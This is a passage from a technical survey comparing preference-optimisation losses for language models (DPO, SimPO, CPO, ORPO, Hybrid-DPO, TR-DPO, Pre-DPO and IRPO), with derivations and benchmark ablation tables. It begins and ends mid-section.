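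DPO's leads of 2.6 points over the likelihood reward and 3.4 over the posterior reward are then 1.3 and 1.7 standard deviations, too little to be confident about either. The true uncertainty is probably smaller, because every model answers the same instructions and some of the errors cancel. DPO's result is also less likely to be a fluke because its two best settings scored similarly, at 16.06 and 16.25. The evidence that both alternatives improve on the SFT model is much stronger, with gains of 6.1 points for the likelihood reward and 5.3 for the posterior reward. The 0.8-point gap between them could easily be chance.

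A single GPT-4 judge produced all of these scores, and Liu and colleagues did not collect human judgments because of the cost. The posterior reward also produced much longer outputs than the others, so its score depends heavily on how well the length correction works, and a small error could change its 0.8-point gap with the likelihood reward.

Most of the models had about 7 billion parameters, and the effect of model size is untested. The rewards would have been hard to tell apart in a repeat on Tülu 2, because DPO's best gain there was under 2 points. An alternative that achieved 70% of that gain would have trailed DPO by about 0.6 points.

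Later comparisons included practical reference-free methods and more starting models. *AlphaDPO* (2024) tested DPO alongside CPO, ORPO and SimPO, and *Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) compared DPO with SimPO on Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models.

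## What do practical reference-free methods add?

The bare posterior reward performed worse than DPO and led to very long answers, and developers who want to avoid a reference policy rarely train on it unmodified. SimPO averages the log-probability over tokens and adds a fixed target margin. CPO adds a supervised loss on the better response. ORPO also has a supervised loss, but it compares odds instead of probabilities and skips the separate supervised stage. SimPO is the most widely used of the three, and *MDPO* (2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning, lists it among the most popular preference optimisation methods. The ablations below, in which researchers removed or added one component at a time, all date from 2024 and used models with at most 13 billion parameters.

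### Length normalisation

The SimPO loss of Meng and colleagues is

L_SimPO = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log p_θ(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log p_θ(y_l|x) − γ )

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is the target margin. Without γ and the two divisions by length, this is the posterior-reward loss.

Length normalisation addresses the runaway response length that the bare loss produces. It gives two responses the same reward if their tokens are equally probable on average, whatever their lengths, so a pair no longer gets a large weight merely because its better response is longer.

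For a response of 250 tokens, SimPO and DPO scale the total log-probability about equally, even though SimPO's β is usually between 2 and 2.5 and DPO's best value in Liu and colleagues' test was 0.01. SimPO divides the log-probability by the response's length, so a β of 2 multiplies the total by 2/250, or 0.008.

Meng and colleagues removed each component in turn, starting once from a Mistral SFT model and once from Mistral-7B-Instruct. AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled.

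| Training | SFT model: AlpacaEval 2 | SFT model: Arena-Hard | Instruct model: AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct model: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.4 | 1.3 | 17.1 | 12.6 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 16.6 | 32.1 | 21.0 |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9 | 9.4 | 19.1 | 16.3 |
| SimPO with γ = 0 | 16.8 | 11.7 | 30.9 | 20.5 |

Length normalisation accounts for most of SimPO's gain on AlpacaEval 2. Without it, the models produced long, repetitive text. The ablation that removes it may somewhat understate how well the summed reward can perform, because values of β and γ that suit averaged log-probabilities may not suit summed ones.

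Length normalisation shortened outputs by 18% to 21% in three of the four comparisons, but lengthened them by 6% on AlpacaEval 2 for the Instruct model. Held-out responses provide better evidence that it removes a length bias. Without normalisation, the trained model tended to assign higher average log-probabilities to longer responses, with a rank correlation of 0.82. The correlation was 0.59 after DPO and 0.34 after SimPO, close to the SFT model's.

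DPO can use length normalisation too. On the Mistral SFT model, dividing each log-ratio by length raised DPO from 15.1 to 21.0, almost level with SimPO, so dropping the reference policy contributed little to SimPO's lead there. On the Instruct model, however, the same change lowered DPO from 26.8 to 21.7. Meng and colleagues point out that the preference pairs for the SFT model have a strong length bias, while the better and worse responses for the Instruct model have similar lengths.

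### The target margin

DPO subtracts a different reference margin from each pair, SimPO subtracts the same γ from every pair, and the bare posterior reward subtracts nothing. In SimPO, a pair's weight falls to one half when the better response leads by γ/β in average log-probability. The best values for the Mistral SFT model were γ = 1.6 and β = 2, which give a lead of 0.8. At that lead, the better response's tokens are about 2.2 times as probable as the worse response's, by geometric mean. For the Instruct model the lead was only 0.12. This difference may explain why setting γ to zero lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.7 points for the SFT model and 1.2 for the Instruct model.

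As the margin γ increased, the reward ranked responses more accurately, but the win rate rose and then fell. A larger margin also lowered the average log-probability of the better responses, so it can worsen one of the problems that a supervised loss is meant to solve.

Meng and colleagues describe DPO's reference margin as an implicit target margin for each pair, which would make γ a fixed substitute for it. Consistent with this, adding γ to DPO, which already has the reference margin, barely changed its score on the SFT model (15.1 to 15.2) and lowered it on the Instruct model (26.8 to 23.0).

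γ is only a loose substitute for the reference margin, though. The reference margin was negative on most of Liu and colleagues' held-out pairs, but γ is always positive. DPO measures improvement over the SFT model, whereas SimPO sets the same target whether the SFT model already ranks a pair correctly or gets it badly wrong.

### One pair under three losses

Suppose that partway through training, a pair looks like this:

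| Response | Tokens | log p_ref(y\|x) | log p_θ(y\|x) | Policy average per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer | 300 | −156 | −150 | −0.50 |
| Shorter | 200 | −110 | −112 | −0.56 |

The next table shows how the reward gap and the pair's weight in training depend on which response people preferred. It uses β = 0.1 for the bare loss and DPO, and β = 2 for SimPO.

| Loss | Reward gap, longer minus shorter | Weight if the longer is better | Weight if the shorter is better |
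|---|---|---|---|
| Bare posterior reward | −3.8 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| DPO | 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| SimPO, γ = 0 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| SimPO, γ = 1.6 | 0.12 | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The bare loss ranks the shorter response first because that response has fewer tokens. It gives the pair a high weight if people preferred the longer response and almost no weight otherwise. DPO ranks the longer response first because the policy has moved towards it by 8 units since training began. SimPO also ranks the longer response first, but only because its tokens are slightly more probable on average. With γ = 1.6, SimPO gives the pair a high weight whichever response people preferred.

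The losses also differ in how far they push the two responses apart. If the longer response is better, the DPO weight has already fallen below one half. For the SimPO weight to reach one half with the longer response unchanged, the shorter response's log-probability would have to fall from −0.56 to −1.3 per token, or from −112 to −260 in total.

### Is SimPO still maximum entropy reinforcement learning?

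Çağatan and Akgün present SimPO as maximum entropy reinforcement learning with two additions, length normalisation and a target margin. Cancelling Z(x) gives the bare posterior reward, and they state that neither addition follows from the derivation. They describe normalisation as scaling the temperature, β, with response length, and the margin as a fixed replacement for the one the reference policy supplies.

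Changing the temperature in this way breaks the cancellation. If β becomes β/|y| in the formula for the reward, subtracting one reward from the other leaves

β log Z(x) · (1/|y_w| − 1/|y_l|)

The leftover term is zero only when the responses have equal lengths, and it can be large. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a cap of 500 tokens and zero reward for every string, log Z(x) is about 5,190. For responses of 300 and 200 tokens at β = 2, the leftover term has a magnitude of about 17, while a 90% preference corresponds to a reward gap of 2.2.

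A different objective does lead to SimPO's reward:

maximise the average of r(x, y) + (β/|y|) · (1 − log p_θ(y|x))

At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one response to another must not change the total. The derivative with respect to each response's probability must therefore equal the same constant, c(x). That derivative is r(x, y) − (β/|y|) log p(y|x), which gives

r(x, y) = (β/|y|) log p*(y|x) + c(x)

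The constant cancels between two responses to the same instruction, leaving exactly SimPO's reward. The objective is concave, so this solution is its maximum. For any finite set of responses, exactly one value of c(x) makes the probabilities add up to one, so the normalised reward can still represent any set of Bradley–Terry preferences.

SimPO without its margin is therefore the optimum of a single objective, but not of the maximum entropy objective. Its objective divides each response's contribution to the entropy by the response's length, so it rewards randomness per token. Short responses are slightly favoured by the leftover term β/|y|, which is 0.01 for a 200-token response at β = 2.

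The two objectives also treat length differently. Under the maximum entropy objective, two equally good responses get the same total probability, so the tokens of the longer one must be more probable on average. SimPO's objective gives them the same average log-probability per token, which is closer to how language models already behave.

Gibberish is still a problem, but a smaller one. Under SimPO's objective at β = 2, a 300-token response needs a lead of about 23 to match all meaningless strings combined, even with no cap on length. As with the bare loss, that lead has to come from the starting model.

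No choice of entropy term produces the target margin. With equal rewards and γ = 1.6, SimPO gives each response a 17% chance of being preferred, so the two chances add up to only 34%. The rest is hard to count as ties, because the standard datasets record a winner for every pair. Meng and colleagues compare γ to the home advantage in sports versions of the Bradley–Terry model, but the home side is known before the match, whereas SimPO always gives the advantage to the response that lost. The margin makes the policy exaggerate preferences. If people prefer one response 90% of the time, the reward gap that minimises the loss is 2.2 with γ = 0 and about 3.7 with γ = 1.6.

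### Mixing the fixed margin with the reference margin

*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) interprets SimPO's γ as the effect of a hypothetical reference policy that favours the better response by the same per-token amount on every pair. Length-normalised DPO with this policy as its reference is the same as SimPO.

Such a policy can exist when each instruction has one pair, but not when the data include all three pairs from a ranking of responses A, B and C, because A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. The imagined policy also ranks every training pair correctly, so nobody could construct it without the labels.

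The interpretation does suggest a useful family of losses. Write m_θ and m_ref for the policy and reference margins computed from per-token averages. The mixed loss is

−log σ( β m_θ − αβ m_ref − (1 − α)γ )

With α = 0 this is SimPO, and with α = 1 it is length-normalised DPO. Values in between use part of the reference margin and part of the fixed one.

Zhao and colleagues tested the components on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using pairs that the model generated and a reward model ranked. After three epochs, they measured length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with two judges.

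| Loss | GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Llama-3-70B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.9 | 57.8 |
| DPO + fixed margin | 41.7 | 59.0 |
| DPO + mixed reference | 40.2 | 60.7 |
| DPO + length normalisation | 44.3 | 61.4 |
| DPO + length normalisation + fixed margin | 42.8 | 61.0 |
| DPO + length normalisation + mixed reference | 47.5 | 61.9 |
| SimPO, further tuned | 48.4 | 60.9 |
| RainbowPO | 51.7 | 63.9 |

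Length normalisation improved results under both judges. Adding the fixed margin to length-normalised DPO did not help, which again suggests that this margin is useful mainly when the reference margin is missing.

The evidence for the mixed reference is less consistent. Adding it to length-normalised DPO raised the score by 3.2 points with the GPT-4 judge but only 0.5 with the Llama judge, and the result was slightly below tuned SimPO with the GPT-4 judge. RainbowPO combines the mixed reference and length normalisation with a longer learning-rate warm-up or similar adjustment, and it weights each pair based on the reference policy's uncertainty. Removing the mixed reference from RainbowPO lowered the score by 1.1 points with the GPT-4 judge and raised it by 0.7 with the Llama judge. Removing length normalisation lowered the scores by 6.0 and 6.5 points, respectively.

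*AlphaDPO* is another intermediate method, with a margin that adapts to each pair by balancing the policy against the reference policy. It scored 46.6 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 32.3 on Mistral-7B-Instruct, above its DPO baselines. RainbowPO and AlphaDPO both need reference log-probabilities, so they lose SimPO's saving in computation.

### CPO and the supervised loss

Like the DPO loss, the bare loss can fall while the better response becomes less probable. A supervised loss on that response counteracts the fall. CPO, which Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) developed for translation in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, adds it to the posterior-reward loss with a weight of 1:

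L_CPO = −log σ( β log p_θ(y_w|x) − β log p_θ(y_l|x) ) − log p_θ(y_w|x)

Xu and colleagues present the preference term as an approximation to DPO. Their reference policy is an ideal policy, p_w, that matches the preferred translations. They prove that the posterior-reward loss is, up to a constant, an upper bound on the resulting DPO loss. *InPars+* (2025), a paper on synthetic data for search systems, describes CPO in the same way.

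The bound has little bearing on ordinary DPO, whose reference is the SFT model. The proof also assumes p_w(y_w|x) = 1, which leaves no probability for y_l, so the "constant", the average of β log p_w(y_l|x), is minus infinity. In a careful limit, the bound applies to −β times the policy margin, which is the loss of Rafailov and colleagues' unlikelihood baseline and has no minimum. Choosing a uniform reference policy gives the preference term exactly, without a bound.

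The supervised term comes from a constraint that keeps the policy close to p_w, but its effect is easier to defend by experiment. Xu and colleagues trained ALMA, a 13-billion-parameter translation model, on about 22,000 pairs. For each source sentence, two automatic quality models scored a human translation, one from GPT-4 and one from ALMA, and the best and worst became the preference pair. The scores below come from one of those quality models, KIWI-XXL, and are averaged over five languages.

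| Training | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.50 | 82.66 |
| Supervised loss only | 81.99 | 82.42 |
| DPO | 81.36 | 82.07 |
| DPO + supervised loss | 82.42 | 84.74 |
| CPO | 82.43 | 85.74 |

DPO alone slightly harmed the model, and adding the supervised loss produced most of CPO's advantage over it. Replacing the SFT reference with a uniform one made no difference for translation into English and added 1.0 point for translation out of English. By the calibration Xu and colleagues use, a difference of that size agrees with human judgment about 75% of the time. CPO's success in translation is therefore mainly evidence for the supervised loss.

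The selection of preference pairs and the evaluation of results relied on the same quality models, but human ratings also improved. Four bilingual raters scored 400 Chinese-to-English translations from 0 to 6, and the average rose from 4.86 before CPO to 5.16 after it.

As written, the formula is mostly supervised training. At β = 0.1, the preference term's gradient with respect to each log-probability has a magnitude of at most 0.1, while the supervised term's gradient with respect to the log-probability of y_w always has a magnitude of 1. Code that averages the supervised loss over tokens would change this balance. But supervised training alone achieved much less than the two terms together, so training against worse translations matters.

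### ORPO and the odds

Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, start from a weakness of supervised fine-tuning itself. When they trained a 350-million-parameter model only on the better responses in a dialogue dataset, the log-probability of the worse responses rose too. Their method adds a penalty on the worse response during supervised training, so a pre-trained model needs only one stage. ORPO uses the average probability per token,

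P(y|x) = exp( (1/|y|) log p_θ(y|x) )

and the odds, P/(1 − P):

L_ORPO = −log P(y_w|x) − λ log σ( log odds(y_w|x) − log odds(y_l|x) )

Using odds instead of plain probabilities requires a milder contrast between the probabilities of the two responses. For a modelled preference of 90%, the better response must have nine times the odds of the worse one. If P(y_l|x) is 0.4, its odds are 0.67, so the better response needs odds of 6, or a probability of 0.86. With plain probabilities and β = 1, P(y_w|x) would have to be nine times P(y_l|x). Since P(y_w|x) cannot exceed 1, P(y_l|x) could be at most 0.11.

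Hong and colleagues saw this difference when training on UltraFeedback. With the probability ratio, the average log-probability of worse responses quickly fell below −4, a probability of about 2% per token. With the odds ratio, it fell that far only after the model began to overfit.

Zhao and colleagues show that when the two responses have similar average probabilities, ORPO's preference term is close to a length-normalised posterior reward with

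β = 1 / (1 − P(y_l|x))

At P(y_l|x) = 0.6, ORPO's β is 2.5, which is within SimPO's usual range. It falls towards 1 as the worse response becomes less probable, which weakens the training signal. ORPO, which appeared two months before SimPO, already contained length normalisation.

The supervised term does not always prevent the better response's probability from falling. On Mistral 7B, λ = 0.1 raised the probability of the better responses without lowering that of the worse ones. With λ = 0.5 the two probabilities moved apart, and with λ = 1 both fell. On MT-Bench, a test of 80 multi-turn questions, the larger λ made the model worse at extraction, mathematics and reasoning but better at role-play and the humanities.

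ORPO may work better when it starts from an SFT model rather than a pre-trained one. Meng and colleagues got better results this way, but it means training is no longer single-stage.

### A supervised loss or a smaller learning rate?

A supervised loss may stabilise CPO and ORPO, but it had mixed effects on SimPO. When Meng and colleagues added one to SimPO on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 53.7 to 41.4. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, still below the 68.7% the model scored before preference training. Zhao and colleagues found that a supervised loss also lowered the chat score of length-normalised DPO, from 44.3 to 39.9 with the GPT-4 judge.

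A smaller learning rate was a better compromise for SimPO. The mathematics scores here come from a different version of the GSM8K test, without worked examples in the prompt.

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Before SimPO | 26.0 | 78.5 |
| Learning rate 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 |
| Learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 |

At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO kept a higher chat score than the version with a supervised loss and lost only 1.5 points in mathematics. Meng and colleagues say that the small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of pre-trained models help SimPO stay close to its starting point without a KL penalty. The effect of the learning rate depends on the model. Changing it made little difference on Gemma-2-9B-it, where SimPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 51.1 to 72.4 while GSM8K went from 87.4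 to 88.0.

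## Does the reference policy hold training back on pairs it ranks wrongly?

DPO trains the policy to favour the better response more strongly than the reference policy does, but generation uses only the policy's probabilities. This matters when the reference policy ranks a pair wrongly, giving the worse response the higher probability. The policy can then improve on the reference policy enough to bring the DPO loss close to zero while still favouring the worse response. This mismatch between training and generation is the main argument for dropping the reference policy. Without a reference policy, a pair keeps a high weight in training until the policy itself ranks it correctly.

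### How often DPO reverses a wrong ranking

Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) documented the problem in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on an Anthropic dataset of human preferences and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. When the held-out loss was lowest in the Pythia run, the model had corrected its ranking of fewer than 10% of the pairs it initially ranked wrongly. Until then, the loss fell mostly because the policy margin grew on pairs that the model already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy, measured by the policy's probabilities, rose substantially only long after overfitting had begun. The other two models behaved similarly.

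DPO's objective doesn't by itself explain the wrong rankings. Chen and colleagues used a dataset that records what share of raters preferred each response to work out how a perfectly trained policy would rank each pair. Depending on β, an ideal version of Zephyr's DPO model would rank 90% to 100% of the pairs correctly, with a median of 99%. The real model ranked 42% correctly. The ideal figure is probably too high, because unanimous votes from a few raters count as near-certain preferences, but the gap is so large that most of it must come from training that ends far from the optimum.

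How far the DPO loss must fall to correct a wrongly ranked pair depends on β. If the reference policy favours the worse response by c units of log-probability, Chen and colleagues prove that the policy being trained ranks the pair correctly exactly when the DPO loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). The loss on every pair starts at 0.69. For c = 45, about one standard deviation of the margins Yang and colleagues measured, it has to fall to 0.011 at β = 0.1, but only to 0.49 at β = 0.01.

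A policy can rank a pair wrongly in this sense and still write good answers. Some wrong rankings only reflect response length. Dividing log-probability by length raises the ranking accuracy of Zephyr's DPO model from 42% to 54%. A policy also writes one token at a time rather than choosing between two finished responses. A detailed answer has a huge number of possible wordings, each with a tiny probability, so the policy can give detailed answers most of the time even if each of them is less probable than one particular short answer.

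### Where the gradient fades

In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues call the problem "premature satisfaction" and illustrate it with one pair. The reference margin is −3 and the policy margin has risen to −1, so the policy still favours the worse response. With β = 1, the pair's weight in the DPO gradient is σ(−2), or 0.12. Without the reference margin, the weight would be σ(1), or 0.73.

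Their method, Hybrid-DPO, removes the reference margin only where it is negative:

L_Hybrid = −log σ( β [ policy margin − max(0, reference margin) ] )

This loss equals the DPO loss on pairs that the reference policy ranks correctly and the posterior-reward loss on all others. Each pair gets the larger of the two losses' weights.

| β | Reference margin | Policy margin | DPO weight | Weight without a reference | Hybrid-DPO weight |
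|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −1 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | −45 | −15 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | −45 | −15 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The last two rows use more realistic margins. At β = 0.1, DPO has almost stopped training on the pair with a third of the distance left. At β = 0.01, where DPO scored best in Liu and colleagues' Mistral experiments, the pair keeps most of its weight. Premature satisfaction should therefore do the most harm at larger β.

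### How much does clipping help?

Yuan and colleagues tested whether a better reference policy would make clipping unnecessary. They computed reference margins on the UltraFeedback training pairs with three versions of Llama-3-8B: the pre-trained model, the SFT model and a model trained with SimPO. Better-trained models ranked fewer pairs wrongly, but even the SimPO-trained one got about 45% wrong. That figure uses summed log-probabilities, while SimPO trains on averages per token, so the model may rank some of those pairs correctly by the measure it was trained on.

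The best-controlled test of clipping trains DPO and Hybrid-DPO from the same SFT model, which is also the reference policy, with β = 0.01 and all other settings equal. Hybrid-DPO raised ranking accuracy by policy probability from DPO's 55.9% to 60.4%, and the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.3% to 28.8%. Judges preferred its answers to DPO's in 55.9% of direct comparisons. Adding a supervised loss to DPO instead raised the win rate only to 26.1%, even with the best of five weights for that loss.

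A gain of 4.5 points is surprisingly large for β = 0.01. At that value, clipping should change most weights only slightly, unless the margins are much larger than those in the table above.

The version of Hybrid-DPO in the main benchmark results also uses a SimPO-trained model as its reference policy and requires an extra margin of 10 units of log-probability on every pair. Each cell below gives the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score, then the Arena-Hard score. TR-DPO, described below, updates its reference policy during training.

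| Method | Mistral 7B, SFT | Mistral 7B Instruct | Llama 3 8B, SFT | Llama 3 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 22.6 / 7.9 | 35.1 / 15.4 | 24.3 / 23.0 | 40.9 / 31.5 |
| CPO | 13.1 / 6.4 | 34.9 / 21.0 | 22.3 / 12.2 | 38.1 / 30.0 |
| SimPO | 27.3 / 11.2 | 38.4 / 20.5 | 30.7 / 30.1 | 46.0 / 32.1 |
| TR-DPO | 24.9 / 9.5 | 36.5 / 18.2 | 31.8 / 31.0 | 46.7 / 32.5 |
| Hybrid-DPO, full version | 32.8 / 13.9 | 38.9 / 25.2 | 34.7 / 33.5 | 49.5 / 35.2 |

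The full version scores highest throughout, but in an ablation on the Llama 3 models, clipping accounts for only about half of its lead over DPO. The last column averages the length-controlled and raw win rates over both models.

| Version | SFT model, length-controlled | SFT model, raw | Average change from full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Hybrid-DPO | 34.7 | 33.6 | – |
| No extra margin | 33.2 | 32.5 | −1.5 |
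| SFT model as reference policy | 29.3 | 27.1 | −4.1 |
| Clipping only | 28.8 | 28.5 | −4.2 |
| DPO | 24.3 | 21.9 | −8.9 |

With clipping alone, Hybrid-DPO scores below SimPO's 30.7 and TR-DPO's 31.8 on the same SFT model. Most of the remaining gain comes from the SimPO-trained reference policy, which requires a complete additional training run. Yuan and colleagues didn't test that reference policy without clipping, so it is unclear how much clipping adds once the reference policy is better.

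The baselines may also be somewhat undertuned. Yuan and colleagues chose between two values of β for each method by comparing held-out loss, which Kruzhilov showed to be a poor way to choose β.

Clipping may bring back some of the posterior reward's length problem. Pairs whose better response is longer are more likely to have a negative reference margin, and Hybrid-DPO gives these pairs more weight. On Mistral 7B Instruct, Hybrid-DPO's raw win rate is 47.9, nine points above its length-controlled score, while DPO's raw win rate is almost four points below its own length-controlled score. This suggests that Hybrid-DPO writes much longer answers on this model. Its length-controlled lead over SimPO is only half a point.

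### When the reference policy is right to disagree

Hybrid-DPO assumes that the labels are correct. If a label is wrong, the SFT model's opposite ranking is useful information. The fading weight that slows DPO's correction of real ranking errors then limits the damage from the bad label, whereas Hybrid-DPO keeps training the policy until its ranking matches the label. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may amplify label noise.

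With random labels, the ideal policy keeps the full reference margin under DPO, none of it under the posterior reward, and half of it under Hybrid-DPO. Suppose the reference policy, which is the SFT model, favours response A over response B by a margin of m. Hybrid-DPO subtracts m from the trained policy's margin when the label favours A and subtracts nothing when it favours B. These two cases balance when the trained policy's margin is m/2.

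Some evidence suggests that models shouldn't train harder on difficult pairs even when the labels are right. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, trained DPO models on half of the data and used the loss on the other half to measure how difficult each pair was. Training only on the easier pairs gave better results for four SFT models on two datasets. On UltraFeedback, discarding the harder half improved AlpacaEval 2 win rates by 9–16% over DPO. Larger models could use more of the difficult pairs. The best share of the data to train on rose from 64% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 81% for a 14-billion-parameter one.

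Gao and colleagues doubt that wrong labels are the main cause, because reversing the labels on the most difficult 40% of pairs did not help. But if only some of those labels were wrong, reversing all of them would have introduced new errors. They also ran this test on a small dataset known for its quality, while difficult pairs did more harm on UltraFeedback, which has known labelling errors. Finally, they did not measure difficulty by the reference margin, so the pairs they discarded may differ from those that Hybrid-DPO emphasises.

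In *FocalPO* (2025), DPO did worse when wrongly ranked pairs got extra weight and better when correctly ranked pairs did. This seems to contradict Hybrid-DPO more directly, but *FocalPO* ranks pairs by the ratio reward. In the example with margins of −3 and −1, the ratio reward already favours the better response by 2, so *FocalPO* counts the pair as correctly ranked and, like Hybrid-DPO, gives it extra weight. The methods disagree about pairs on which the policy's margin has fallen since training began.

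Even with perfect labels, higher ranking accuracy does not necessarily mean better answers. Chen and colleagues compared the ranking accuracy of Pythia 2.8B with its win rate on 500 training prompts, judged by GPT-4. Both rose early in DPO training, but once the model's weights had moved far from their starting point, accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The held-out loss was still falling then, so the usual check for overfitting would not have revealed the decline.

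They then multiplied the reference margin by factors from 0 to 2 and trained a model with each. A factor of 0 gives the posterior-reward loss and a factor of 1 gives DPO. Accuracy and win rate again moved in opposite directions among the models that had changed most during training, and they agreed better when the factor was larger. Chen and colleagues suggest that widening the margins too much damages the general writing ability a model acquires in pre-training. Their model was small by current standards, and the losses had no length normalisation, so this may not apply to SimPO.

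### Updating the reference policy during training

Other fixes change the reference policy instead of clipping its margin. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) introduces TR-DPO, which updates the reference policy during training. The hard version copies the current policy into the reference policy every τ steps. After every step, the soft version replaces the reference policy's parameters with a weighted average of those parameters and the current policy's, which have weight α.

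A hard update resets the ratio reward of every response to zero, so a pair whose weight has fallen to 0.12 returns to 0.5 and the policy can continue to correct the ranking. Gorbatovski and colleagues aimed instead to prevent over-optimisation, the decline in quality as a policy moves away from its starting point. They argue that when the weights shrink, the loss becomes almost flat, so a model that has started to lower the probability of both responses has difficulty reversing this.

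In their tests on Pythia 2.8B, TR-DPO produced better answers than DPO at the same large KL divergence from the SFT model. Results on general instructions were mixed in size:

| Llama 3 8B | SFT model: AlpacaEval 2 | SFT model: Arena-Hard | Instruct model: AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct model: Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2 | 15.9 | 40.3 | 32.6 |
| TR-DPO, soft (α = 0.8) | 27.3 | 21.3 | 43.5 | 34.7 |
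| TR-DPO, hard (τ = 32) | 27.7 | 20.2 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

The AlpacaEval 2 scores are length-controlled. Gorbatovski and colleagues took the DPO scores from Meng and colleagues instead of training their own baseline. When Yuan and colleagues trained both methods, TR-DPO's lead on the Llama SFT model was 7.5 points instead of more than 9, and its leads on the two Mistral models were 2.3 and 1.4 points. With Pythia 6.9B and α = 0.6, TR-DPO lost to DPO more often than it won on both dialogue and summarisation.

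In the soft version with α = 0.8, the reference policy trails the policy by about a quarter of a training step, so the ratio rewards stay near zero and every pair keeps a weight of about 0.5. This is almost the unweighted update that Rafailov and colleagues found could make a model degenerate. The soft version's good scores show that a nearly constant weight doesn't always make a model degenerate.

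### Using a trained model as a guide

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, train the SFT model once with DPO or SimPO, then train the original SFT model again with the first trained model as the reference policy. They describe the reference policy as a way to weight the data. This reference policy has already been trained on the pairs, so its margins indicate which ones the model can learn.

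This gives less weight to pairs that the guide failed to learn, whereas Hybrid-DPO gives them more. Suppose the SFT model favours the worse response by 20 on three pairs and β = 0.1. The table shows each pair's weight at the start of the second run.

| Guide's margin after the first run | Pre-DPO weight | Hybrid-DPO weight with the same guide |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| −18 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
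| −30 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

Pre-DPO improved the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score in all eight comparisons, by 2.5 points on average, although several of the gains are small enough to be noise.

| Starting model | DPO | Pre-DPO, guide trained with DPO | SimPO | Pre-DPO, guide trained with SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, SFT | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
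| Qwen2.5 7B, SFT | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

Longer training doesn't explain the gains. Two epochs of ordinary DPO scored 11.0 and 35.2 on the Llama models, compared with 12.5 and 39.3 for Pre-DPO with the same compute. It is less clear whether the guide must be trained on the same pairs. Pan and colleagues split UltraFeedback in half and trained a guide on each part. On one half, DPO scored 11.6, and Pre-DPO scored 13.9 with the guide trained on those pairs and 12.9 with the other guide. On the other half, the scores in the same order were 13.9, 14.1 and 13.8, which are effectively equal.

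These results came without clipping, so a model can improve on DPO without giving more weight to wrongly ranked pairs. They also make it more likely that the SimPO-trained reference policy would have improved Yuan and colleagues' results on its own.

Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, also recommend improving the reference policy rather than removing it. They focus on distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones and tend to lose rare behaviours. They argue that DPO's gradient on a preference pair vanishes if the reference policy gives the good but rare response almost no probability. In ordinary DPO the gradient can't vanish this way at the start, when every pair has a weight of 0.5, but it can vanish before the response becomes common. In their experiments, small language models did better when preference training came before distillation.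 But the distilled model was both the starting point and the reference policy in the comparison, so the result doesn't isolate the reference policy's effect.

### Learning the reference margin from the data

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *IRPO*, replace the SFT model with p_w, the unknown policy that produced the better responses in the dataset. They also lower the reward of responses that p_l, the policy behind the worse responses, would make probable. The loss then depends only on the ratio p_w/p_l, which a classifier can estimate. The classifier learns to predict the probability d that a response was the better one in its pair, and log [d/(1 − d)] is its estimate of log [p_w/p_l]. The loss is

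L_IRPO = −log σ( β [ policy margin − (log-odds of y_w − log-odds of y_l) ] )

where the log-odds are log [d/(1 − d)]. This is the DPO loss with a reference policy proportional to p_w/p_l, so the policy is really anchored to that ratio and not to p_w itself.

If the classifier gives the better response a probability of 80% and the worse one 30%, the reference margin is 2.2. A good classifier ranks most pairs correctly, so few reference margins are negative. But reference margins are also small compared with policy margins of tens of units, so IRPO should behave much like the posterior reward alone. Its scores on Llama 3 8B Instruct fit this, with a raw win rate of 45.3 and a length-controlled win rate of only 40.0.

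Jang and colleagues therefore also tested a length-normalised version, which resembles SimPO with a learned margin for each pair instead of the fixed γ. The scores below are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The two Llama columns use the same starting model but pairs ranked by different reward models.

| Method | Llama 3 8B Instruct, first set of pairs | Llama 3 8B Instruct, second set | Mistral 7B, SFT | Mistral 7B Instruct |
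|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 39.0 | 46.6 | 15.1 | 25.4 |
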